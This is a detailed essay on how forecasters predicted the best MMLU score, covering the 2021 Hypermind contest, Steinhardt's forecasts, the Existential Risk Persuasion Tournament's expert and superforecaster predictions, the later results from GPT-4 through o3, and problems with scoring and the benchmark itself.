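# Forecasts of the best MMLU score in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

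## The MMLU test and the forecasts made before the tournament, 2020 to mid-2022

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a multiple-choice exam for AI language models that covers 57 subjects. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, AI experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record on earlier, short-range questions) predicted the best MMLU score in 2024 and in 2030. Both groups' forecasts for 2024 were too low, the superforecasters' by more. The significance of these errors depends partly on how predictable the score was in mid-2022. By then, other forecasters had already made very inaccurate predictions about the same exam.

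### The exam

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because existing tests kept becoming too easy for models. Researchers had introduced GLUE, a collection of language tasks, in 2018, and the top models beat the human scores within a year. Models beat the human scores on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, in about the same time. Both tests mostly measured linguistic skill. Models had trained on all of Wikipedia and thousands of books, but nobody was testing how much of that content they had learned.

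Students collected MMLU's 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Every question has four options, and the score is the percentage a model gets right. Testers show the model up to five solved examples and then the question, and take as its answer whichever of A, B, C or D it gives the highest probability. They don't require the model to explain its answer.

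In one of the college biology questions, 1 person in 400 has a cancer caused by a completely recessive allele, and the test-taker must find the share of the population that carries the allele but isn't expected to get the cancer. The options are 1/400, 19/400, 20/400 and 38/400. The test-taker has to know the Hardy-Weinberg rule and apply it. If 1 in 400 people have two copies, the allele's frequency is the square root of 1/400, or 1/20, and the share with exactly one copy is 2 × 1/20 × 19/20, or 38/400.

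Random guessing scores 25%. Workers with no special training, hired on Amazon Mechanical Turk, scored 34.5%. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored 43.9%, while the three smaller versions did no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model tuned to answer questions, scored 48.9%.

The 89.8% for human experts, at the top of the scale, is a rough estimate, since no group of experts sat the exam. Hendrycks and colleagues used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile on the real exams behind the questions (around 87% for the medical licensing exam, for instance), and made what they call an educated guess where no such figure existed. The 89.8% therefore roughly represents the combined score of very good candidates each answering only in their own field, and a single person would be unlikely to reach it.

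In 2020 the team was unsure whether building bigger models would be enough to solve the test. The best understanding at the time was that a model ten times larger needed about five times as much data, so the team worried that there would not be enough text on the more esoteric subjects.

### Percentiles, resolution and calibration

Forecasters usually predict a quantity like an exam score by giving percentiles, values that the outcome has a stated chance of not exceeding. For example, someone forecasting next year's best score might give 50% as the 5th percentile, 57% as the 50th (the median) and 64% as the 95th. This forecaster sees a one-in-twenty chance that the score will be 50% or lower, an even chance that it will be 57% or lower, and a one-in-twenty chance that it will be above 64%. Determining the actual outcome at the end of the year, under rules stated in advance, is called resolution.

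Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often things happen, and it can only be judged over many questions. If the question resolves at 68%, outside a forecaster's 90% range, that one miss is little evidence of poor calibration, because even well-calibrated 90% ranges miss one time in ten. If only seventy out of a hundred such ranges contain the result, the forecaster is drawing them too narrow.

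Forecasters commonly make their ranges too narrow, even when they practise. *Personal Forecasting Retrospective 2020-2022* (Lifland, 2022) reviews Eli Lifland's long record on several forecasting sites. Nearly all of Lifland's very confident yes-or-no predictions had come out right, but on questions about quantities, results fell in the extremes of the forecast ranges too often: "my tails are, on average, not long enough."

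### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley and one of MMLU's authors, commissioned forecasts of MMLU scores through Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. He described the contest in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). It stayed open until the end of September and covered four benchmarks: MMLU, the MATH set of competition mathematics problems, and two tests of computer vision. For each benchmark, forecasters gave a probability distribution for the best score on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool across the four dates, with more money for the later dates. Between 60 and 70 people took part.

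"State of the art" here means the best score that anyone had reported for an eligible system by the date. Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a later question meant to resolve identically, reproduces the rules. Developers must not have trained the model specifically on MMLU data. They need not have released the model, but its score must appear in a published paper or through a lab's official channel, such as a company blog post. Doubtful cases are decided by a public leaderboard. A lab could therefore have a much better model without affecting the answer if it didn't report the score, so forecasters had to predict publication as well as capability.

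The crowd's estimate for June 2022 was 57.1%. From UnifiedQA's 48.9%, that would have been a gain of about eight points. (The leaderboard also listed a fine-tuned GPT-3 at 53.9%, which the contest's rules would exclude if the tuning used MMLU's own questions.)

DeepMind exceeded the estimate about ten weeks after the contest closed, when it reported 60.0% for a model named Gopher in December 2021. In March 2022 it reported 67.6% for another model, Chinchilla, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). The leaderboard lists Chinchilla at 67.5%, which became the contest's result. This was also higher than the 63.4% that the forecasters expected for June 2023, fifteen months after DeepMind reported Chinchilla's score.

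| Score | What it is |
|---|---|
| 25.0% | Random guessing |
| 34.5% | Mechanical Turk workers, 2020 |
| 43.9% | GPT-3, 2020 |
| 48.9% | UnifiedQA, 2020 |
| 57.1% | Contest forecast for June 2022 |
| 60.0% | Gopher, December 2021 |
| 63.4% | Contest forecast for June 2023 |
| 67.5% | Chinchilla, March 2022 |
| 89.8% | Estimate for human experts |

DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it about four times as much text. DeepMind's researchers had found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, whereas the older rule favoured size. Chinchilla scored more than seven points higher than Gopher on MMLU, a gain that someone projecting scores from the growth of computing budgets would have had little reason to expect.

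The crowd's distribution should still have left more room for surprises, because the MMLU result fell in its far tail, outside the 90% range. The same happened on MATH, where forecasters expected 12.7% and the best model scored 50.3%. The vision forecasts were closer. Forecasters expected 73.0% on recognising actions in video and 70.4% on resisting deliberately misleading images, and the results were 75.3% and 66.6%.

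Two of the four results, on MATH and MMLU, fell outside the crowd's 90% ranges. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would miss two or more about 5% of the time. The real figure is higher because scores on both tests rise when language models improve, so the two misses were closer to a single surprise. However, both results were far outside the ranges, which counts against the forecasts.

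### Whose fault was it?

The forecasters may not have been trying hard. Steinhardt calculated that the prize money was about $80 per forecaster for each benchmark, or $20 per question, which would not pay for much research. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution people could enter, so some of the crowd's overconfidence may have come from the software. Other possible explanations are that the forecasters were more used to geopolitics than to machine learning, or that the best forecasters did not take part.

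Steinhardt found all of this plausible but still thought the progress was surprising. The main evidence was a separate forecast, for which Steinhardt paid around $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record and a particular interest in AI. Samotsvety received better pay than the earlier forecasters and used a better tool, which put no limits on the shape of the distribution. Even so, the score that Google's Minerva model reached on MATH in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

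That answer is good for MATH but weaker for MMLU, which Samotsvety's forecast did not cover and where the interface's limit on the width of forecasts probably did matter. Lifland, who had entered the contest, had written in the notes on the MMLU forecast, "Why is the max SD so low???" (SD is standard deviation, the measure of width). Commenting on Steinhardt's post, Lifland gave a 40% chance that the limit had made the difference between the MMLU result falling inside and outside the 90% range, at least for Lifland's own forecast and perhaps for the crowd's. Lifland thought the MATH result would very likely have fallen outside the range even without the limit.

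But a cap on width can't explain why the middle of the distribution was ten points too low. If anything, a forecaster who wanted a longer upper tail and couldn't draw one had a reason to shift the whole distribution upward. One contestant later suggested, in a comment under Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), that the current scores, which Hypermind displayed next to the question, may have anchored the less informed forecasters.

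Lifland puts less emphasis on software than on the many people who started working on language models after GPT-3. Lifland underestimated how many easy improvements they would find, and also gave too little weight to how fast scores usually rise on a new language benchmark. Evidence of that pattern was available in 2021. Scores had risen quickly on GLUE and SuperGLUE, as the MMLU paper notes on its first page.

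Steinhardt thought the median machine-learning researcher would have forecast even less accurately than the contestants. Steinhardt had found the crowd's 2021 forecasts surprisingly optimistic, and believed most colleagues expected even slower progress. When the group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

This is thin evidence, as Steinhardt more or less admitted, because no researchers had registered predictions that could be checked. Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023), which looks back at the same contest, also found none from other researchers. The only evidence is one professor's recollection and his impression of what colleagues thought. In 2023, when he had formal forecasts from AI experts to examine, Steinhardt reversed the judgement.

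The contest is also weak evidence about superforecasters. Planned Obsolescence calls the Hypermind forecasters superforecasters, but Steinhardt called them professional forecasters in his 2022 post, and the XPT recruited different people. The MMLU and MATH results also don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. Lifland cautioned against updating too strongly on so few data points, and mentioned an earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, that had found weak evidence of overestimation.

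### What was public by July 2022

An attentive person could have known quite a lot about MMLU in the first weeks of the XPT, because Steinhardt spent an hour with a research group in July 2022 and wrote most of it down in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (2022).

The best score was 67.5%. It had risen by about 1.2 points a month since GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020. Scores on most benchmarks rise quickly at first and then slow down, but Steinhardt judged that MMLU was past its early period of fast gains, and assumed that progress would continue at three quarters of the previous rate, or 10.8 points over a year.

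A higher score was also possible without new ideas. Google had just published Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical and technical text. It scored 75.0% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model that matched Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the other 38 would gain 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, over Chinchilla and reach 74.2%. No such model existed. To build one, Google and DeepMind would have had to pool their methods, or one of them would have had to train something new. Steinhardt gave that about a 65% chance.

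The main reason for caution was that a year might pass without a new leading language-model paper. Steinhardt counted six since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers appear at random at that rate, the chance of a year with none is e^−1.7, or about 18%.

For June 2023, Steinhardt gave 74% as the 18th percentile, 82% as the median and 89% as the 75th percentile. The median relies on adding the trend to 74.2%, a score no model had yet reached. Adding the same 10.8 points to Chinchilla's actual result gives only 78.3%. The Hypermind crowd, only weeks after its first miss, had a median of 72.5%, lower than the combination of two existing models. Steinhardt said in the post that the crowd's median looked too low.

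Simple extrapolation gives a rough forecast for 2024, the earlier of the two years in the XPT's question. If the best score rose 1.2 points a month from March 2022, it would pass the estimated expert accuracy of 89.8% in the autumn of 2023. At half that rate, it would reach about 84% by the end of June 2024. Metaculus forecasters expected a higher score than this slower rate implied, with medians of 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025. Their question had opened to the public on 4 July 2022, and Steinhardt's post quoted both medians.

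## What the tournament asked, what each group forecast, and the first check in 2023

The XPT opened in June 2022, a few weeks before Steinhardt wrote down what was publicly known about MMLU, and forecasters could revise their answers until 31 October. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) wanted to compare views on how likely nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI are to cause a catastrophe by 2100, as it explained in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). Nobody can check those forecasts for decades, so FRI added dozens of questions that would resolve sooner, including the one about MMLU. It hoped to learn whether people who forecast the near future well hold different views about the distant future.

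### Who took part

About half of the 169 forecasters were superforecasters. The rest were experts on AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) counted 80 experts and 89 superforecasters when it announced its first accuracy results in September 2025, but an earlier FRI article about the AI forecasts gives 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), the published paper by Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, gives no counts in its abstract.

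The split matters little for MMLU, because most participants didn't answer every question. Only 27 to 32 superforecasters answered another AI question, about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that human-level AI exists, according to FRI's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* FRI also describes its sample of AI experts as small. The "AI experts" in the MMLU comparison are therefore a fraction of the 80 or 89.

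They weren't a random sample of AI researchers either. In the comments under FRI's announcement, readers cited figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts, across all fields, had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI risk is common in that movement. The readers also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Those who stayed were probably unusually interested in forecasting AI, and may have followed its progress more closely than most of their colleagues.

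Some participants also had doubts about the superforecasters. One wrote afterwards that FRI had apparently counted them as a superforecaster, "but I'm really not." Another had the impression that the selection was not very strict. Participants remembered some baffling answers, including a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050, and an estimate that fewer than 100 more humans would ever live. These are anecdotes from comment threads, and a few such answers would barely move a group's median.

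### Stages and rewards

The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone and then joined teams, where they read each other's written reasons, argued in comment threads and revised their forecasts. In the call for participants, the organizers asked for at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks and offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy.

That is better pay than the Hypermind contest offered, but the work was spread over many topics. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, counted 59 questions. (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives FRI's own total as 172, which probably counts each date separately.) Someone who worked the minimum hours and divided them evenly would have had between 37 and 49 minutes per question, including discussion. One participant noted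 spending about 90 minutes on the first forecast for a single pandemic question. FRI asked people to concentrate on at least 15 questions that it assigned to them, so some may have studied the MMLU question carefully, but many probably didn't.

Accuracy on a question about 2024 is easy to reward because the answer is known within about two years. For the long-run questions, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for correctly predicting other forecasters' predictions. It also tried giving bonuses to people who both wrote persuasive explanations and predicted the other participants' forecasts well.

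The explanations persuaded hardly anyone. Karger and colleagues found that in four months of discussion neither side changed the other's views much, at least on the existential threats their paper covers. McCluskey thought the persuasion stages, which lasted nearly three months, stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. Another participant remembered a team of about a dozen people, mostly with anonymous usernames. Their feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then the participant had forgotten the details of the question.

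### The forecasts

FRI asked forecasters to predict the best MMLU score in 2024 and in 2030. For questions of this kind, it collected each forecaster's 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles.

The Forecasting Research Institute's short accounts of the tournament omit this question's exact wording and eligibility rules, the number of people in each group who answered it, and each group's median and 95th percentile at the first and last stages. These details are in the full 754-page report from 2023 and in *xpt-lib*, the institute's public collection of the tournament's question texts, anonymised forecasts and code. We can also roughly estimate some of the missing numbers from Steinhardt's August 2023 comparison of the two groups' forecasts with others.

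It also shows how much forecasts could change between the stages, at least on the tournament's question about MATH, a set of competition problems. At the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was 55%. Google's Minerva model had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%, so anyone who knew that and still answered 55% was allowing less than five points for further progress. Many superforecasters probably hadn't heard about Minerva. Steinhardt suggested that some may have run out of time, and that the AI experts, whose first forecasts were much higher, may have done better simply because they had seen the Minerva result before the deadline.

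By the last stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH was above 89%. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd had a median of 88.9% for 2024 and gave only a 25% chance that the score would pass the superforecasters' figure, so that figure must have been higher than the median. The superforecasters had raised it by more than 30 points, apparently because of a published test result, whereas months of argument hardly changed their forecasts on the big questions about extinction.

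One participant who argued for high scores pointed to how far the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest had underestimated progress on MATH: "So I take that as a warning to not underestimate future progress!" But McCluskey reported that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was the same sort of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. His one success was with someone who thought it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. That person softened after McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

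Neither argument was specifically about MMLU, and the argument from hype applies poorly to that question. Decades of broken promises are a good reason to distrust predictions about AI, but MMLU scores were measurements, and in the year before the tournament they had exceeded the predictions.

### GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported an MMLU score of 86.4%. Planned Obsolescence noted how close this was to the 89.8% estimated for human experts. Chinchilla had scored 67.5% a year earlier, so the share of wrong answers had fallen from 32.5% to 13.6%. Scores rose by about 1.6 points a month over that year, up from 1.2 points a month between GPT-3 and Chinchilla, whereas Steinhardt had assumed that progress would slow.

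Most of the improvement seems to have come from making the model bigger and training it on more data. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in the standard way, with five solved examples before each question. It didn't train the model specially for the exam, ask it to reason in writing before answering, or let it look anything up. Steinhardt thought several publicly known techniques would probably have raised the score, but nobody had formally documented their results on MMLU, so they couldn't count. No lab reported a better eligible score by the end of June, and Metaculus resolved its question for that date at 86.4%.

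The Hypermind contestant who suspected that the displayed scores had anchored forecasters also took part in the XPT. They skipped its MMLU question because they already knew GPT-4's result, "many months before the public." The XPT closed at the end of October 2022, so they must have known at least four months before GPT-4's release. A model that scored in the mid-80s already existed while the other participants were discussing how high the score might be in 2024.

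A commenter objected that inside information should be welcome in prediction markets. The reply was that someone who learns a secret under a confidentiality agreement has a duty not to trade on it, even if the market would benefit. One abstention can't have changed a group's median much. The episode matters more because it shows that the public record, which was all most forecasters had, was months behind the labs.

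### Steinhardt's check

In August 2023, Steinhardt checked how the various forecasters had done, including himself. Three were easy to check because they had forecast the score for 30 June 2023. The result fell at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast from July 2022. The Metaculus crowd's forecast from the same time was slightly higher, and so did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August 2022, nearly a month after Steinhardt published his reasoning, but the result was still far outside their range. They did better on MATH, where the best score of 69.6% fell inside their fairly narrow range.

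The XPT had no question for 2023, so Steinhardt needed a substitute for the 2024 result. He used the Metaculus crowd's current forecast for 2024, reasoning that it had an extra year of information and that the same crowd had just done well. Its median for MMLU was 90.2%. He then checked what probability the crowd gave to a score above each XPT group's 95th percentile, which would have been 5% in every case if the crowd and the groups had agreed.

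| Chance of passing the group's 95th percentile, according to Metaculus | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | about 50% | about 25% |
| XPT AI experts | about 30% | about 15% |

The top left figure shows that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MMLU was about 90.2%, because the crowd saw a 50% chance that the score would pass that percentile and a 50% chance that it would pass 90.2%. In October 2022, the superforecasters therefore thought there was about a 5% chance of a score above 90% in 2024.

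The crowd gave the score only a 30% chance of passing the experts' 95th percentile, so that percentile must have been higher than 90.2%. Steinhardt adds that the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was smaller for the experts than for the superforecasters. Since the experts' 95th percentile was also higher, their median must have been higher than the superforecasters'. Every XPT median, including the experts', was below 90.2%.

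News as big as GPT-4 does change probabilities, but a well-calibrated forecaster should rarely see a 5% chance become a 50% chance within a year. If events that started at 5% rose to 50% more than one time in ten, more than 5% of them would happen, so the original 5% would have been too low. By the same arithmetic, a rise from 5% to 30%, as in the experts' case, should happen at most one time in six. If the Metaculus crowd was right in 2023, the superforecasters had either been fairly unlucky or set their range too low, and the case against the experts was weaker.

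The Metaculus forecasters had seen GPT-4 and the superforecasters hadn't, but that explains little of the gap between their forecasts. In July 2022, long before GPT-4, the Metaculus median for June 2024 was already 88%, and a year of news raised it by only about two points. That 2022 median was already close to the top of the superforecasters' range, though both groups were working from the same public information.

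A better objection is that Steinhardt was judging one forecast by another. The Metaculus crowd had been tested on this exam for only one date, and a few dozen people who were right about 2023 could easily be wrong about 2024. If they were too optimistic, the XPT groups would look worse than they deserved. Steinhardt was also a competitor, and he compared the groups with the crowd whose forecasts most resembled his own. He acknowledged the method's limits, calling a forecast that differed widely from Metaculus only "arguably" bad, whereas one that the actual score had already passed would be "definitely" bad.

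The dates may not match either. Metaculus asked about 30 June 2024, while Steinhardt says only that the XPT's question was about 2024. If the XPT's deadline was later in the year, the comparison makes the XPT forecasters look better than it should, because the record could rise in the extra months but not fall.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, about level, followed by the XPT's AI experts, the XPT's superforecasters and finally Hypermind. He thought the superforecasters had probably underpredicted progress systematically, while the experts, whose medians were similar to his, were probably overconfident in the tails. Two years later, FRI also scored the experts above the superforecasters on this question, because they had given the score actually reached a probability of 25%, compared with the superforecasters' 7.2%.

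The evidence for that last judgement is clearest on MATH, where Steinhardt had made his own forecast for 2024. His median was 80.7%, nearly the same as the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5%, halfway between their 95% and a perfect score. The Metaculus crowd gave a 7% chance of a score above 97.5% and a 15% chance of one above 95%. Steinhardt attributed the difference between his range and the experts' to practice, since most new forecasters don't realise how wide a 95% range has to be.

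Steinhardt had expected AI researchers to do worse than the professional forecasters, and he suggested two reasons they had done better. Researchers who sign up for a tournament may be better forecasters than those who don't. They had also put in some effort. The expert views he had in mind in 2022 came from hallway conversations, while XPT participants were asked for numbers and paid a little for good ones. He guessed that effort explained at least part of the difference, which made him somewhat more hopeful that experts could forecast accurately with a bit of training and the right incentives.

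## The outcome and the 2025 scoring

The Metaculus crowd was almost exactly right about 2024, so its forecast did not make Steinhardt's 2023 comparison unfair to the XPT forecasters. The crowd's median for 30 June 2024 was 90.2%, and ten days before that date Anthropic reported 90.4% for its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The crowd's July 2022 median for June 2025 was 93%, which was also about the best score by that date.

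### From GPT-4 to 93%

GPT-4's 86.4% remained the best score for almost nine months. In December 2023, Google reported 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and announced that it was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. Google was comparing it with a rough estimate of 89.8% for human experts.

Google got that score by having Gemini Ultra write out 32 worked answers to each question. If enough of them agreed, the most common answer counted. Otherwise, Google used the single answer the model would give by default. On the standard test, with five solved examples and no written reasoning, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4's score. Google also tried the 32-answer method on GPT-4 and got 87.3%.

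Microsoft responded within days by extending a prompting method that its researchers had developed for medical exams, which raised GPT-4's score to 90.1%. Prompting also helped Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 88.7% on the standard test and 90.4% when asked to write out its reasoning.

In September 2024, OpenAI reported a score of 92.3% for o1, a model it had trained to reason at length before answering. Until then, testers could choose whether to have a model write out its reasoning, but o1 had this step built in. OpenAI's next model of this kind, o3, scored about 93% in April 2025.

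| Date | Model | Best reported score | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 86.4% | Five examples, immediate answer |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 90.0% | Vote among 32 worked answers |
| December 2023 | GPT-4, tested by Microsoft | 90.1% | Elaborate prompting |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | Five examples, written reasoning |
| September 2024 | o1 | 92.3% | Long reasoning built into the model |
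| April 2025 | o3 | about 93% | Long reasoning built into the model |

Metaculus' *On January 1, 2025, which frontier AI lab will have* (2024) asked which lab would have the public model with the highest MMLU score on that date. The answer was OpenAI. The 44 forecasters had given Anthropic 26.7% and Google DeepMind 16%.

### The published result

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the experts had given the achieved outcome a 25% probability and the superforecasters had given it 7.2%. The institute didn't specify the outcome in its summary.

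The date the question asked about is also unclear. According to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, the tournament asked about 2024 and 2030, but FRI wrote on social media that participants were predicting the best score by June 2025. FRI scored all the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so June 2025 may just be the cut-off for that scoring. It could also be a mistake, or the question may have had a later deadline than Steinhardt thought. The best score was 90.4% at the end of June 2024, 92.3% at the end of that year and about 93% in June 2025. This difference of two or three points matters a lot because the superforecasters gave little probability to scores this high.

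The phrase "probability of the achieved outcome" is also ambiguous. Nobody gives much probability to a score of exactly 90.4%, so the figures must refer either to a score at least that high or to a range around it.

"At least as high" is the much more likely meaning. FRI presents the low percentages as evidence that forecasters underestimated AI, but a low probability on a narrow range wouldn't show that. A forecaster could give 7% to the half-point around the true score, split the other 93% equally above and below, and have made an excellent forecast. FRI also averages the MMLU figures with those for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That question asked for a year, so the natural probability to report is the chance of a gold medal by a given year.

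### From five percentiles to one probability

XPT participants didn't directly state the chance of passing any particular score. They gave five percentiles, and FRI had to work out the rest.

A hypothetical forecaster gives 72% as the 5th percentile, 79% as the 25th, 83% as the median, 86% as the 75th and 90% as the 95th. The chance of a score above 88% must be between 5% and 25%, because 88% lies between the 75th and 95th percentiles. If the probability is spread evenly between those two percentiles, the chance is 15%, since 88% is halfway between 86% and 90%.

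The forecaster told us only that the chance of a score above 92% is at most 5%. A more precise figure depends on the shape we assume for the tail. If we spread the last 5% evenly between 90% and a perfect score, eight tenths of it lies above 92%, which makes 4%. Alternatively, the chance of a higher score fell from 25% to 5% between 86% and 90%, and we could assume that it keeps falling by a factor of five every four points. Two more points would then divide it by the square root of five, leaving 2.2%. A normal curve drawn through the median and the 95th percentile gives 1.7%.

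| Assumed shape | Above 88% | Above 92% | Above 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, reaching up to 100% | 15% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Same proportional fall with every point | 11% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Normal curve | 12% | 1.7% | 0.02% |

The three methods give roughly the same probability at 88%. At 92% the highest probability is more than twice the lowest, and at 98% it is about fifty times the lowest, even though all three methods use the same five numbers from the forecaster. If the real score is above a forecaster's 95th percentile, the probability credited to them therefore depends partly on the method used in the scoring code.

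The group's forecast also depends on how individual answers are combined. If five people put the chance of a score at 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 25%, their median is 4% and their average is 8%. FRI used medians to measure the participants' accuracy as a crowd, but it doesn't specify in its summary whether the 7.2% is a median, an average, or a probability read off the group's combined percentiles.

The tournament's platform sometimes recorded one person's five percentiles as separate submissions a few seconds apart. The Forecasting Research Institute wrote code to recombine them, but in a handful of cases it discarded valid forecasts. This probably had little effect on the MMLU figures, though with perhaps thirty people in a group, a few missing answers could change the decimals.

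### Which score fits the figures?

The score FRI used can be roughly inferred from the 7.2%. Steinhardt's comparison implies that the superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 was about 90.2%. If FRI read the 7.2% off the group's combined percentiles, the score must have been slightly below that, because a score beyond the 95th percentile would have been given a probability below 5%. Gemini Ultra's 90.0% fits well. The later scores of 90.1% and 90.4% also fit well, given that Steinhardt's figures are rounded, but o1's 92.3% is too high.

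The experts' figure is weak evidence in the same direction. It is exactly 25%, the result they would get if the score equaled their 75th percentile, and 90% is the kind of round number people choose for a 75th percentile.

But if FRI averaged the participants' individual probabilities, then 92.3% or even 93% is possible, because a few forecasts with long tails can pull the average above 5%. A score of about 90%, from before September 2024, seems the better guess, but running FRI's public data through the different methods would settle it.

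Whether the superforecasters' 90% range contained the result depends on which score is used. A score of 90.0% is just inside the range, while 92.3% is outside it, in the far right tail, where Steinhardt thought a result would make a forecast "obviously" wrong.

### How solid is a score of 90%?

A model can have several MMLU scores, depending on how it is prompted. Gemini Ultra's two results are 6.3 points apart, which is more than the 5.9 points between GPT-4's original score and o1's. The rules that Metaculus copied from the Hypermind contest don't cover prompting, so a lab could try several methods and report the best result. Forecasters in 2022 were therefore predicting both how good the models would be and how much effort labs would put into scoring well on MMLU.

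They may also have had to consider whether to allow calculators. A commenter on *AI Forecasting Two Years In* who wanted to exclude calculators from the MATH benchmark thought they were fine for MMLU, since many of the real exams it draws on allow them.

Another worry is that models have seen the questions before. MMLU's questions came from free websites, and labs train their models on text from the web. The ban on training specifically on MMLU data does little to prevent labs from including the questions by accident. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues tested for this in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023) by removing one wrong option from each MMLU question and asking the model to fill it in. GPT-4 produced the exact missing option 57% of the time.

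Some of those options are easy to guess. If three answers to a question are "1 only", "2 only" and "both 1 and 2", most people could supply "neither". The 57% still makes it hard to believe that all the questions were new to GPT-4, but we can't conclude from it that the model had memorised more than half the exam, or work out how many points, if any, it gained from familiarity.

Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain errors. They checked 5,700 questions by hand, 100 from each subject. Some questions had the wrong answer in the key, and others had no correct option, had more than one, or were too unclear to answer. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the questions they checked.

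These errors put a ceiling on honest scores. A perfect test-taker would correctly answer the 93.5% of questions that are sound. If they matched the key on the flawed questions only by chance, they would do so a quarter of the time, adding 1.6 points for a total of about 95%. The true ceiling could be a point or two higher, because a question can be badly worded and still have an obvious intended answer.

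With a ceiling of 95%, Gemini Ultra's 90.0% leaves 5 points to gain, and o1's 92.3% leaves 2.7. The 2.3-point difference between them is almost half of the mistakes that a model could still correct. Progress that would have added ten points in 2021 can add only two or three this close to the ceiling. A different prompt can also add that much, so scores near the top are less and less useful for judging which model is better.

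The ceiling also counts slightly against the theory that the best models have memorised the answer key. A model that had memorised it could score close to 100% by reproducing even the key's wrong answers, but the best models reached only about 93%.

Because of this compression, an XPT forecaster in 2022 who expected rapid progress but suspected that the answer key was unreliable had good reason to put very little probability above 95%. One who took the exam at face value might have spread some probability all the way to 100%. For the invented forecaster above, ending the even spread at 95% instead of 100% would lower the chance of passing 92% from 4% to 3%, so the more careful forecaster would get less credit for the score that o1 reached. Gema and colleagues published their count two years after the forecasts, so few participants are likely to have thought about errors in the key in any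 detail.

### The 2030 question

FRI has not yet scored the second half of the question, about the best score in 2030. The record can't fall, so the answer will be at least the 93% reached in 2025, and errors in MMLU's answer key make a score much above 97% unlikely. Any median forecast for 2030 below 93% is therefore already too low. Participants whose median was 98% or 99% were probably right about AI progress but underestimated the effect of the errors in the answer key.

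The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives neither group's median for 2030, and the institute doesn't mention MMLU among the questions it looks forward to resolving that year.

The labs have also largely moved on from the original MMLU. In 2025, Anthropic's announcements featured a version translated into other languages, and Meta's featured MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with up to ten options per question. o3's score may no longer be the record in late 2026, but the flawed questions leave room for only a few more points. Models have improved since o3 in ways that MMLU can't measure.

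The MMLU question that Metaculus opened in July 2022 closed on 29 June 2025 with forecasts from 47 people. It was still unresolved in November. The questions listed next to it included one about Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test that researchers built because the top models were scoring above 90% on MMLU. Sixty people had forecast the best score on that exam before 2026, with a median of 50.1%.

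## What the miss shows about experts and superforecasters

If the AI experts' 25% and the superforecasters' 7.2% are probabilities of the same event, the MMLU result favours the experts by about 3.5 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right about MMLU should now be about 78% confident in the experts. Someone who initially trusted the superforecasters three times as much, because of their record on other topics, should now be roughly undecided.

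A good forecaster can easily give a 7% chance to something that then happens, because 7% events happen about one time in fourteen. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. If all 38 had asked for quantities, a calibrated group should have seen two or three results land in the top 7% of its forecast distributions.

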